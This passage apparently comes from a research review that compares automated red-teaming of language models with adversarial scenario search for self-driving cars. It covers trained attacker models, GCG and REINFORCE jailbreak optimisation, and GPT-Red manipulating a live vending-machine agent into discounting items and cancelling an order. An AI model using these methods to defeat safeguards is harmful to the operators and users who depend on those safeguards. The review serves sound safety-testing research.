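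Wallace and colleagues caution that this result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't cover. GPT-Red received the scenario, the goal and the place for its text, so the comparison did not test whether it could identify that an agent could be attacked there.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live system, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first received a description of the machine and a simulation for practice. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

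OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, even though it could test its drafts. OpenAI also reports that failures fell sixfold on its hardest benchmark for direct injections, in which the attack is part of the conversation.

The 4% figure is for GPT-Red, which had never trained against GPT-5.6, although GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks. A successor to GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. GPT-5.6 also did less well on sets of strong attacks, tasks and domains that its training had left out, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Mislabeled cases account for some of the failures.

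### Attackers for goals unseen in training

A tester often has a new requirement to check as well as a new target. An attacker trained to draw out offensive replies may be of little use for testing whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that takes its goal as a written description.

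A large model first turns each description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging replies. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives an example and a disguise and writes an attack. A judge model applies the rubric, and GRPO updates the attacker. The best reward scheme gave 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that did not contain a readable attack. A group of failed attacks can therefore still train the attacker to use the correct format, but it provides no information about the target.

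| Goals | Untrained | Trained | Best result on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.9% | 85% | – |
| Unseen | 20.9% | 29.4% | 37.8% |

The middle column shows the version that did best in validation on the training goals. The last column shows a version trained against a different target. Its result is the best of several on the test goals, so it probably overstates what a tester could expect.

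Training multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on familiar goals and by 1.4 to 1.8 on unseen ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because a judge model scored success on the familiar goals while fixed programs checked it on the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated examples had drifted from what the program checked for.

But the attacker also showed signs of overfitting. Success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, while success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that training beyond the first pass may have fitted the attacker too closely to its training goals. A tester without examples of the future goal can't easily tell when to stop training.

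The written examples and disguises also supplied much of the variety, since the attacker tended to use whatever it received. On average, the trained attackers' successful attacks were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on unseen goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

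### What carries over to a new target

When a trained attacker is used on a new target, it still attempts attacks, follows the required format and has a stock of strategies. These are useful when targets share weaknesses. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against GPT-4.1 succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models that it had not been trained against. It attacked over several turns and could react to each model's replies, so part of what it had learned was how to adapt.

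What an attacker must relearn for a new target depends on how that target differs from the old one. The REINFORCE attacker in the Gemma experiment had learned a single prompt, which did not work on most other models. GPT-Red had learned a much wider range of attacks and could query its target, but this was not enough against a defender that had trained on its attacks. A new goal can also require knowledge that the old ones did not, such as what a harmful software package looks like.

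An attacker can be adapted to a new target without repeating the whole training. Lee and colleagues saved every prompt that their attacker wrote while training on Gemma-2B. For each new target, they tested the saved prompts, kept the ones that worked, and repeated only the second stage of training. This worked clearly better than using the old attacker unchanged on all five new targets they tried. On Llama-2-7B, a full first stage took almost 42 hours and the second stage took two hours, so most of the time saved comes from not searching for the prompts again. Whether the original training was worth the time depends on how many targets and goals share it.

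The shortcut works only if some of the stored prompts succeed on the new target. If none do, the attacker has no examples to imitate and gets no training signal, just as when every attack in a GRPO group fails.

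## Search methods carried from one input space to the other

Attackers trained on one language model can work on others, and researchers have also applied some search methods from driving to text and vice versa. If a method works in the new input space with little change, researchers may have kept it to its usual space partly out of habit. If it works only after the inputs are re-encoded, the encoding accounts for part of its success.

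In most of the cases below, the method kept its rule for choosing the next input almost unchanged when it moved to the other input space. The experiments seldom show that this rule produced the gains. A fixed pool of prompts, a classifier that takes little compute, or a capable language model often explains the gains at least as well.

### Bayesian optimization over a pool of prompts

A Gaussian process needs distances between inputs. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) computes these distances from sentence embeddings. Most points in the embedding space correspond to no text, so the search can't just move to the most promising point. Instead, it chooses only from a large pool of prompts fixed in advance.

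Bayesian red teaming first tests random prompts and fits a surrogate model to their scores. It then picks batches of prompts with high expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt might beat a reference score. A penalty discourages prompts that share wording with earlier successes. To limit computation, the method refits the surrogate on only a well-spread subset of the results.

Sentence embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, far more than the 10 to 20 parameters at which Bayesian optimization tends to struggle in driving. Searching within a pool of existing prompts makes this less of a problem, because the surrogate model only has to rank those prompts and the search can't test extreme combinations of embedding values that no prompt has.

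In the main test, each method sent 20,000 prompts to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. The table shows the percentage that a classifier marked as offensive. "Classifier ranking" sends the prompts that look most offensive on their own and does not adapt to the replies. The last column shows the estimated highest percentage any search could reach without editing prompts, which is the random success rate multiplied by the pool size and divided by 20,000.

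| Pool | Prompts | Random | Surrogate | Classifier ranking | Surrogate and classifier | Surrogate with edits | Limit without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 39.1 | 40 |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 44.0 | 6 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 9 |
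| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 79 |

The surrogate beat random choice on every pool. It found roughly two thirds of the available failures on ConvAI2 and roughly four fifths on Empathetic Dialogues, but it did far worse than classifier ranking on the OPT-66B pool. The penalty on shared wording may explain part of that gap, since the surrogate's successes there were more varied. When Lee and colleagues gave the surrogate the classifier's rating as an extra input, its success rate rose from 11.4% to 52.5%, so the embedding had evidently omitted or obscured information that the rating supplied.

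The largest gains came from editing the prompts in the pool. A second language model suggests replacements for single words, one surrogate picks the prompt to edit, and another picks the edit. This method reached 44.0% on ConvAI2, about seven times the limit for unedited prompts. The main comparison has no version that picks edits at random, so it is unclear how much the surrogates added beyond the editing itself.

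The score also overstates the benefit of edits. The classifier reads the prompt and reply together, so a ruder prompt can count as a failure even if the reply is mild. Lee and colleagues ran a second test that excluded prompts that looked offensive on their own. The best version with edits scored 15.6% on Bloom, down from 41.2%, and 21.2% on ConvAI2, down from 45.0%. It still scored nearly three times as high as the best baseline.

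### Adaptive stress testing of a language model

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, kept the objective of adaptive stress testing, which is to find failures that are also likely. The state is the conversation so far, and the disturbance is a passage that an attacker model adds to it. If the attacker adds passage a to the text s and the target replies with y, the reward is

α · U(y) + ζ · U(a, y) + γ · log p(a | s) / length(a).

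U is the probability that the content is unsafe, as estimated by the judge model Llama Guard. The weights α, ζ and γ balance the terms. Because U can take any value between 0 and 1, the search needs no equivalent of a miss distance.

The likelihood p(a | s) is the probability that the target itself would have written the attacker's passage. It is one possible natural input distribution for text. It suits the models in this study, which were not trained to follow instructions and only continued a text, because such a model could reach the failure without any attacker. It is a poorer guide to what real users type.

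Dividing the log-probability by length also changes the objective. Suppose a 10-token passage and a 20-token passage both average a log-probability of −3 per token. Their totals are −30 and −60, so the longer passage is far less likely, yet both get the same likelihood reward. The driving version adds up log-probabilities, so it would give the shorter passage a higher likelihood reward.

The solver came from language-model training. At each turn, the attacker writes two passages, the reward ranks them, and training makes the attacker more likely to write the better one. Hardy and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-3.1 8B this way, starting from harmless Reddit conversations. Llama Guard rated 39.0% of the target's replies to this attacker unsafe, compared with 7.4% for an attacker fine-tuned on a set of toxicity-testing prompts and 2.6% for an untrained one.

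The trained attacker's passages had an average log perplexity of 3.67, compared with 3.07 for the untrained attacker's. Log perplexity measures how improbable each token is under the target model. Hardy and colleagues describe the trained attacker's passages as almost as likely as ordinary text, but the difference of 0.6 applies to every token. At those averages, a 20-token passage from the trained attacker is less likely than one from the untrained attacker by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000, so it is not a nearly ordinary disturbance by the standard of the driving studies.

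It is also unclear how much the attacker learned about its target. Hardy and colleagues trained four attackers, each based on a different model, and tested each against all four models. The attacker based on Mistral-7B got average unsafe scores between 0.66 and 0.76 on every target, while the one based on TinyLlama never got above 0.07. The targets may mostly have continued in the tone the attacker set. The reward's second term encourages this, because the attacker can earn part of it by writing something unsafe itself.

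### Tree search over test questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search to ordinary questions with checkable answers. It chooses branches by the same rule as adaptive stress testing, but replaces the average reward with the share of new questions that the target got wrong. It also uses this rule at the top level to choose between two trees. A generator model writes questions on new topics in one tree and close variants of earlier questions in the other.

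In adaptive stress testing for driving, a branch of the search tree is an opening sequence of disturbances, and everything later in the simulation depends on it. In ProbeLLM, each node is instead a complete question, and the generator writes its child questions using the search so far as context. Each question passes or fails at once, with nothing left to play out, so later choices can't spoil a good opening and the method drops the random completion step.

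With GPT-5.2 as the generator and 100 questions per benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. The rates were 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, which writes new questions about weaknesses it has found, and 35% to 46% for an adapted version of PAIR.

The version of PAIR compared with ProbeLLM was a weak baseline. It revised a question only while the target was doing badly, whereas the original PAIR revises until the target fails. ProbeLLM also started from questions that the target had already failed, and its generator could search the web and run Python. None of the comparisons used the same generator without the tree, so we can't tell from them how much the tree contributed.

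Other results suggest that the generator had a large effect on the error rate. When the target was DeepSeek-V3.2, the average error rate was 41% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator and 56% with Llama-3.3-70B. The balance between new topics and close variants had no consistent relation to the error rate, but questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of five benchmarks. The selection rule may explain this, but a generator that is repeatedly shown questions the target got wrong might write harder ones along any chain.

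A budget of 100 also gives the selection rule little data about each branch. A branch where 30% of questions fail will have at least two failures in its first three questions about 22% of the time, and its failure rate will then look much higher than it is.

Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, so some apparent failures may be errors in the reference answers. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29% as a target. If the same share of the reference answers used to test it were correct, wrong ones could account for up to about a fifth of its failures.

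A partly overlapping group had earlier rejected Monte Carlo tree search for a similar problem. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method, later called Adaptive Distraction, that adds irrelevant but coherent context to a multiple-choice question until the target model gets it wrong. In the search tree, each version of the question has one child for each wrong answer, written to steer the target toward that answer. They argue that because the number of children is fixed, the search doesn't need to balance exploration and exploitation, and that Monte Carlo tree search would only add computation.

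The fixed number of children is not a convincing reason by itself, since the same balance matters in games with a fixed number of moves. A better reason is that the search can measure each version directly. It asks the target the same question several times and computes r, the share of correct answers. It then expands the version with the highest value of

exp(2/r) / depth.

The search is close to greedy because the value rises 55-fold when r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while moving from the first level to the fourth only divides it by four.

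Even this simple ordering had little effect. The full method found a version that the target always got wrong for 59% of questions, and removing r from the formula lowered this only to 53%. The rate rose to 82% when a classifier first removed questions that looked hard to disrupt, because the remaining questions were easier.

Across seven models, the method reduced average accuracy from 84.3% to 32.3%, while a single prompt asking for a distraction reduced it only to 77.4%. Most of that difference probably comes from making many attempts and keeping those that worked.

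### Language models as scenario writers

Search methods that move from text to driving need to encode scenarios in a form that a language model can write easily, such as a short list of positions and speeds rather than hundreds of precise accelerations. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the space around the tested car into eight regions, such as "ahead" and "front left". A scenario lists a region and a target speed for each of the other cars at regular intervals, and a program turns the list into movements in the CARLA simulator.

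A small "student" model writes ten scenarios at a time. When the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving, a stronger "teacher" model reads the recent results and gives the student a new strategy. This resembles how attacker models revise prompts, with the addition of a separate model that redirects the search when it stalls.

One baseline, the genetic search PAFOT, uses the same grid, so any difference in results from PAFOT comes from how the methods search it. The other baseline, ChatScene, uses a language model to write scenarios but gives the model no feedback from the simulator.

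| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios ending in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average time to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |

On the same grid, the language models produced a collision more often than PAFOT's genetic search did. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 to 136, but its results varied much more between runs. If its collisions took 23.7 seconds each on average, a search at that steady pace could find at most 152 an hour, so a few very fast runs probably raised the hourly average.

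Collisions were easy to cause here, since even ChatScene succeeded in most attempts. The result therefore concerns producing many collisions and offers little evidence about finding rare ones. Ghazal and colleagues also note that they did not test one strong model as both student and teacher, so the benefit of separating the two roles is unknown.

The tested car could have avoided an estimated 60% of the collisions, with estimates of 40% under one of its speed settings and 80% under the other. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had five metres of free space to the side or enough room to stop. The stopping-distance formula gives 32 metres at 20 metres per second and does not include reaction time.

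Language models can also be useful after a search. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one failure found by random mutation and extracts its cause, such as two vehicles' conflicting routes. It then uses fixed rules to build new scenarios that keep the cause but change the weather or the positions of other road users. Some attempts fail because the simulator can't place a vehicle where the scenario requires it, a problem that text searches don't have.

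Training a generator with reinforcement learning needs even less adaptation. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) describes a model that generates the starting positions for a traffic simulation. The simulator runs each scene, and a score measures how dangerous it became. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to generate dangerous scenes, using only the score, as it does when training an attacker model.

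### Gradients through a driving simulator

Accelerations and steering angles are continuous, so every small step along the gradient leads to another valid driving scenario, and the search never has to round its result to real tokens, as it does in text. But the gradient is hard to get because the score depends on the whole simulation.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) showed that a search can work with only part of the gradient. The search sets the steering and acceleration of up to four other cars at each of 80 time steps, which makes up to 640 numbers. The score rewards these cars for getting close to the tested car and penalizes them for leaving the road or hitting each other.

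Changing another car's controls affects the score in two ways. It moves that car, which a simple differentiable model of vehicle motion can predict. It also changes what the tested car observes and therefore how it drives. Including this second effect in the gradient requires differentiating through the program that renders the observations and through the driving system. KING leaves this effect out of the gradient but still simulates the tested car's real reaction in every iteration.

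Suppose the car ahead brakes harder by 1 metre per second squared for one second. It ends up half a metre further back, so KING's gradient predicts a gap half a metre smaller. If the tested car reacts and ends up 0.3 metres further back, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 metres, but the gradient still has the right sign. If the tested car drops back by 0.7 metres, the gap grows and the gradient has the wrong sign. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore expect the second path, through the tested car's reaction, to matter more for driving systems that react well.

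The comparison of the methods used 80 routes with one, two or four other cars, and allowed 180 seconds of computation per route. The tested driver was a neural network that reads a map-like view from above, so the full gradient was available too.

| Method | Routes with a collision | Seconds per iteration | Seconds to reach 50% of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 | 9.7 |
| Bayesian optimization | 65.0% | 1.73 | 14.3 |
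| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 1.40 | 8.2 |
| Full gradient | 75.8% | 3.27 | 16.1 |
| KING | 82.5% | 1.90 | 7.8 |

The gradient helped mainly on the harder routes, since CMA-ES was almost as fast on the first half of the routes. The partial gradient beat the full one because each iteration took less time. In 180 seconds, KING completed about 95 iterations with the partial gradient and about 55 with the full one.

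Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES did about as well as random search, which is unsurprising given that they had roughly 100 to 130 simulations to choose 160 to 640 control values. Each simulation gave them one score, while the gradient gave KING a slope for every value. A tester using these black-box methods would normally reduce the number of values first, for example by holding each control constant for a second. The comparison therefore shows how much a gradient helps with many control values, and it probably helps less with fewer. Within the study, KING's lead over the best black-box method was 19 percentage points with one car, 8 with two and 10 with four, so it did not grow with the number of cars.

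### Driving systems without a usable gradient

KING's gradient does not pass through the driving system, so the system does not have to be differentiable. Hanselmann and colleagues also tested TransFuser, a driving system that uses camera and laser-scanner data from CARLA, whose renderer provides no gradient. With four other cars, KING caused a collision in at least 80% of scenarios. In about 20%, a rule-based expert with full information could not avoid the crash. Hanselmann and colleagues did not compare KING with black-box methods on TransFuser.

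Diffusion models offer another way to search without computing gradients through the driving system. A diffusion model turns random noise into plausible vehicle paths over many small steps, and a tester can push each step along the gradient of a chosen objective. The objective can be a simple measure of collision risk, or it can be learned. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes AdvDiffuser, which trains a model to predict how likely a scenario is to make a given planner fail and follows that model's gradient. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a guided diffusion model controls one car in a simulation while the tested planner, treated as a black box, reacts to it. The guided proposals stay close to the traffic that the model learned from, much as an attacker model's prompts stay close to normal language.

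In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) restored the driving system to the gradient calculation. They tested two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Rendering one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so following a gradient through the images was not feasible. They therefore built a differentiable stand-in for each planner, copying the part that plans the path and replacing the part that interprets images with a small network. This network converts the true positions of the road and vehicles into the internal features that the planning part takes as input.

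The search then adjusts another car's controls by gradient descent through the stand-in. To find different kinds of failure, it also keeps a 5 × 5 grid of attacks, sorted by approach angle and by the difference in arrival times at the meeting point. A separate program looks for an escape path for each attack and rejects the 15% of attacks that have none.

Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients would have taken 4,300, but they assume that it would render every candidate. Such a search could also use the stand-in to avoid rendering every candidate. Their estimate therefore shows the benefit of skipping the renderer, but not how much the gradient adds.

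There is better evidence that the attacks were specific to each planner. Further training DiffusionDrive on the 50 scenes made to attack it lowered its collision rate on a separate benchmark by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training it on the scenes made to attack SparseDrive lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. A generic stand-in for the planners would probably have missed some of these weaknesses.

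The stand-in suits these planners because in about 96% of their collisions on that benchmark, they had detected the other vehicle and still planned badly. But the stand-in always receives the true positions of other vehicles, so a search that uses it can't find failures in which the real planner doesn't detect one.

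## Why driving scenarios and text favor different search methods

Gradients work best when a search can adjust its inputs by small amounts. Driving scenarios allow this because gaps and speeds are numbers, but most driving searches don't use gradients. In text, GCG and many of its successors compute a gradient at every iteration, even though tokens can't change by small amounts. This is mostly because of differences in the tested systems and in what the tester can see of them.

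A gradient has to pass through every calculation between the input and the score. In a driving test, these can include the vehicles' motion, the program that renders camera images, and the driving software, all repeated at every time step. If any of these calculations has no derivative, the gradient can't reach the input through it. For a language model, the calculations are the embedding table, the network and the loss. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, so the software for computing the derivatives already exists. The only discrete step is the choice of token at the start, and representing each token as a one-hot vector lets the software compute a gradient for that choice too.

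The choice of search method depends as much on the tester's access as on the system being tested. A language model's developer can use its gradients, while an outside tester may see only finished replies and have to use attacker models or random changes. Habit may also have influenced the choice, since Nasr and colleagues recount that early attacks on language models tried to repeat the success of gradient attacks on image classifiers.

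### What a gradient costs

A tester without derivatives can estimate them by finite differences, changing one parameter at a time by a small amount h:

∂c/∂xᵢ ≈ [c(x + h·eᵢ) − c(x)] / h.

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. Estimating the gradient this way takes d + 1 simulations for d parameters, or 5 for the four-parameter cut-in. KING's scenarios with four other cars have 640 control values, so one gradient would take 641 simulations, or 16 minutes at about 1.5 seconds each. KING instead uses a backward pass, which works back through the calculation once and gives the slope for every value. A whole KING iteration for these scenarios takes about two seconds.

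Using the gradient saves even more computation for text. *Claudini* counts a forward and a backward pass together as three forward passes, and this pair of passes ranks all 640,000 one-token changes to a 20-token string. Testing each change exactly would take 640,000 forward passes, two and a half times the compute of a standard GCG run. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents shortlists like GCG's as a compromise between the speed of the gradient and the accuracy of exact trials.

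If access to a gradient determines which search method works best, methods with a gradient should beat those without one. KING, which uses a gradient, beat CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization and random search in its controlled comparison. Hanselmann and colleagues also tried Bandit-TD, which estimates the gradient from simulations using a variant of finite differences. It caused collisions on only 29.6% of routes, less than half the rate of random search. Each iteration took 4.4 seconds, so it completed only about 40 iterations in the time allowed.

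Evidence on whether gradients help search over text is mixed. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on ten open models. A random search that swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that lower the loss succeeded on 89% of requests on average, while GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 28%. However, the random search also placed each request inside a fixed template, which GCG did not, and this may account for much of the gap. On the random targets in *Claudini*, gradient methods did far better than methods without gradients.

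Even an exact gradient can mislead the search. *ReGentS* (2024) shows that using gradient descent to reduce the distance between two cars can steer the adversary away from the tested car, and that a step in that direction strengthens the effect. Suppose the tested car is standing still, and the adversary is 10 metres ahead of it and 2 metres to the left. A heading of about 11 degrees to the left points the adversary directly away from the tested car. If the adversary is already heading 15 degrees to the left, turning further left is the shorter way to face the tested car, so the gradient favors a U-turn.

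### Many parameters and the worst case

Suppose a tester knows only that the score cannot change too quickly. A score c has the Lipschitz constant k if

|c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of scenarios. Let each of d parameters run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two scenarios be the largest difference in any one parameter. After some simulations, a dip of depth ε can still hide anywhere that is at least ε/k away from every tested scenario. Each simulation therefore rules out a box with sides of 2ε/k, and covering the whole space takes at least

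(k / 2ε)ᵈ

simulations. With k = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 10ᵈ, or 10,000 simulations for 4 parameters and 10⁴⁰ for 40.

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, give the general form of this limit. After n evaluations, even the best method has a worst-case expected error of order k · n^(−1/d), so guaranteeing an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations for a fixed k. They also show that a method guaranteed to find the optimum of every Lipschitz function must eventually cover the whole space, regardless of the scores it has found. In the worst case, the score is flat almost everywhere with one narrow spike, and a gradient does not help because it is zero on the flat part.

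Malherbe and Vayatis consider these spikes of little practical interest. If the score worsens at least in proportion to the distance from a single optimum, their algorithm's error falls exponentially with n. But the proven rate depends heavily on d. With four parameters, halving the error bound takes about two million evaluations even in the most favorable case, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

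The same kind of assumption is almost useless for tokens. If distance is the number of changed tokens, the nearest untested string is one swap away, so its score may differ by k. To guarantee an error smaller than k, a tester would in general have to try all 10⁹⁰ strings.

The bound suggests using Bayesian optimization when there are few parameters, and using gradients, searching local regions or reducing the number of parameters when there are many. Ramezani and colleagues' results on 40-parameter transmission requirements fit this well, since TuRBO, which searches local regions, succeeded where plain Bayesian optimization failed. In KING's tests, CMA-ES took slightly less time than KING to reach a collision on half of the routes when there were one or two other cars, but with four, KING took 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES took 9.4.

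MFBO-Drive is an exception to this pattern, since it beat random search on a small budget even though each scenario was a list of 461 numbers. Perhaps the score depended on only a few of those numbers. MFBO-Drive also chose from a fixed pool of scenarios, so it couldn't waste its budget on extreme combinations of values.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out any general reason to prefer one search method. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) states it for a finite set of inputs and search methods that never test the same input twice. All such methods perform equally well on average, by every measure of performance, if and only if every way of arranging the same scores among the inputs is equally probable.

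For example, suppose four scenarios have miss distances of 0, 4, 8 and 12 metres, where 0 is a collision, and all 24 ways of assigning these distances to the scenarios are equally likely. Every method needs 2.5 tests on average to find the collision. A search that moves toward smaller miss distances does no better than one that moves toward larger ones. More generally, if M of N inputs fail, finding the first failure takes (N + 1)/(M + 1) tests on average.

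Real scenarios don't meet this condition. Because of physics, gaps of 30 and 30.8 metres are far more likely to give similar miss distances than unrelated ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the corresponding argument for machine learning, where the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a method's assumptions match the problems people have.

Everitt and colleagues also considered scores generated by a random computer program, which makes simple patterns more probable. Some methods then beat others, but no computable method does much better than random search, so a tester needs to know something more specific about the problem than that simple patterns are likely. For example, trying extreme parameter values early worked very quickly on one transmission requirement and not at all on another.

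### Whether nearby inputs score alike

One way to measure whether neighbors have similar scores is a semivariogram:

γ(h) = average of ½(cᵢ − cⱼ)² over pairs of inputs at a distance of about h.

If nearby inputs have similar scores, γ starts low and rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, one input's score is almost no help in predicting another's. For the Gaussian process rule used earlier, γ(h) = v · (1 − exp(−h²/2ℓ²)), so a short range means a small ℓ, and the surrogate predicts well only very close to tested inputs.

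*SAGE* (2026) measured this on three tasks, for prompts written to improve a model's accuracy. It used the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The range was 0.66 on one task and 0.17 to 0.18 on the other two, so a surrogate may work much better on some text tasks than on others. The sample was small, with 58 to 96 prompts per task, and contained only prompts from the search's pool of best candidates, so including bad prompts could change the results. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) likewise reports that similar prompts tend to perform alike, but that slight changes can affect performance a lot, especially near a boundary.

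A surrogate should therefore help when inputs that are close under the chosen distance measure get similar scores. When they don't, a tester would do better with exact trials or with a method that uses only rankings, such as CMA-ES. Bayesian red teaming supports the first point, since its surrogate beat random choice on every prompt pool. In KING's driving tests, however, Bayesian optimization did no better than random search, even though small changes to a car's controls usually have small effects. This is probably because hardly any scenario was close to one already tested.

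### The cost of an evaluation

Fitting a surrogate is worth the time when simulations are slow, but not when evaluations take milliseconds. GCG can also test its 512 candidates per step in parallel because they are strings of equal length for the same model, so its 256,000 evaluations take only 500 successive steps. A Bayesian search that runs 500 simulations one at a time takes the same number of steps. GCG gets less information from each evaluation but compensates by running many more of them.

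Computing gradients takes memory that could otherwise hold more candidates. Cardoso and colleagues set ADAPT to keep 10 prompts when the next step uses gradient-guided swaps and 20 when it does not. They ran BEAST, which has no backward pass, with a beam of 128 strings, and gradient-based GCG with 32 candidates per step.

When simulations take a lot of compute, surrogates and approximate runs that take less should work best. MFBO-Drive's results fit this, since running simulations at low frame rates helped most when the budget was very small. Line search is a counterexample, because it beat TuRBO on the 40-parameter transmission requirements without a surrogate.

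The effect of parallelism is mostly inferred from how the methods work, because the experiments did not compare the same search with different numbers of parallel evaluations.

### Decisions in sequence

If a tester could recognize the best first half of a 50-step braking sequence without knowing the second half, searching the halves in turn would reduce the 10⁵⁰ possibilities to 2 × 10²⁵. Real scenarios can rarely be split this cleanly, but tree search and reinforcement learning can still narrow the search when some early actions are clearly more promising than others.

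Path-planning and reinforcement learning methods need more from the simulator than a final score. Path-planning methods build a failure step by step from states they have already reached. Corso and colleagues explain that most of them must be able to replay a path exactly or restart the simulator from a chosen state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms only need to reset the simulator and step it forward, and they can work despite randomness that the tester doesn't control. The policy they learn doesn't have to store a whole sequence of disturbances, which makes long simulations more manageable. Optimizers such as CMA-ES need only the score, but they have to search over entire sequences of disturbances.

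A prompt is a sequence of tokens too, but a target model normally produces output only after processing all of it. A late word can also change the effect of an early one. Conversations are closer to driving simulations, because each reply gives the attacker an intermediate result to use.

On ACAS X, tree search found near-collisions where random simulation with equal computing time found none. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that tree search would have beaten a good optimizer over fixed sequences. *Dynasto*'results don't fit, since a genetic algorithm over fixed action sequences beat a learned adversary that could react at every step, although that adversary had a poorly chosen reward.

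### How informative the score is

The table compares four common scores.

| Score | What the tester needs | Guidance before the first failure | Main mismatch with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to collision | The vehicles' paths | Usually gradual | Misses failures that don't involve getting close |
| Token-forcing loss | The target's token probabilities | Gradual | Rewards one chosen wording |
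| Judge's rating | Finished replies and a judge | Some, in coarse steps | Includes the judge's errors |
| Pass or fail | A check of the outcome | None | None if the check is correct |

Every test in a pass-or-fail search returns the same result until one fails, so until then the search is in effect working through a list fixed in advance, apart from any random choices. It can beat uniform sampling only if that list starts with inputs that are more likely to fail.

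A judge's rating has no derivative, but a white-box tester can still turn it into a gradient. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* does this by sampling several replies yᵢ to the current input x, rating each one, and following

Σ (rᵢ − average rating of the other replies) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x).

In the "blue teapot" test, suppose three replies have ratings of 0, 0.4 and 1. Each reply's weight is its rating minus the average of the other two. Those averages are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so the weights are −0.7, −0.1 and +0.8. The search looks for token changes that make the best reply more probable and the worst one less probable. If all the replies were refusals, they would give almost no indication of which changes to make, so the method also includes a reply that a tester wrote or that an earlier attack produced.

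The experiments kept GCG's settings the same except for the score, which makes this one of the best-controlled comparisons for text. On HarmBench requests, the new score roughly doubled the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defense called circuit breakers, it raised the rate from 2% to 50%. In one example with the usual loss, GCG had made the agreeing first words more than 60% likely, but the model's reply continued harmlessly. The judge-based score takes more computation per step because the target has to write full replies.

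A more detailed score does not always help. In the highway tests by Awasthi and colleagues, probability of improvement missed a group of failures more often with the smoothly varying displacement score than with the coarse status code.

### Learned proposal distributions

A tester can also improve a search by drawing candidates from a better distribution. Raising the share of candidates that cause failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 saves as many tests as a very good optimizer might.

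Language models are convenient proposal distributions for text because a tester can describe the goal to them in words. A model trained on ordinary traffic needs further training or guidance toward danger, because ordinary traffic contains very few crashes. This difference probably explains much of why attacker models are popular for text, but that is an inference, and it is weaker because language models are also used to write driving scenarios.

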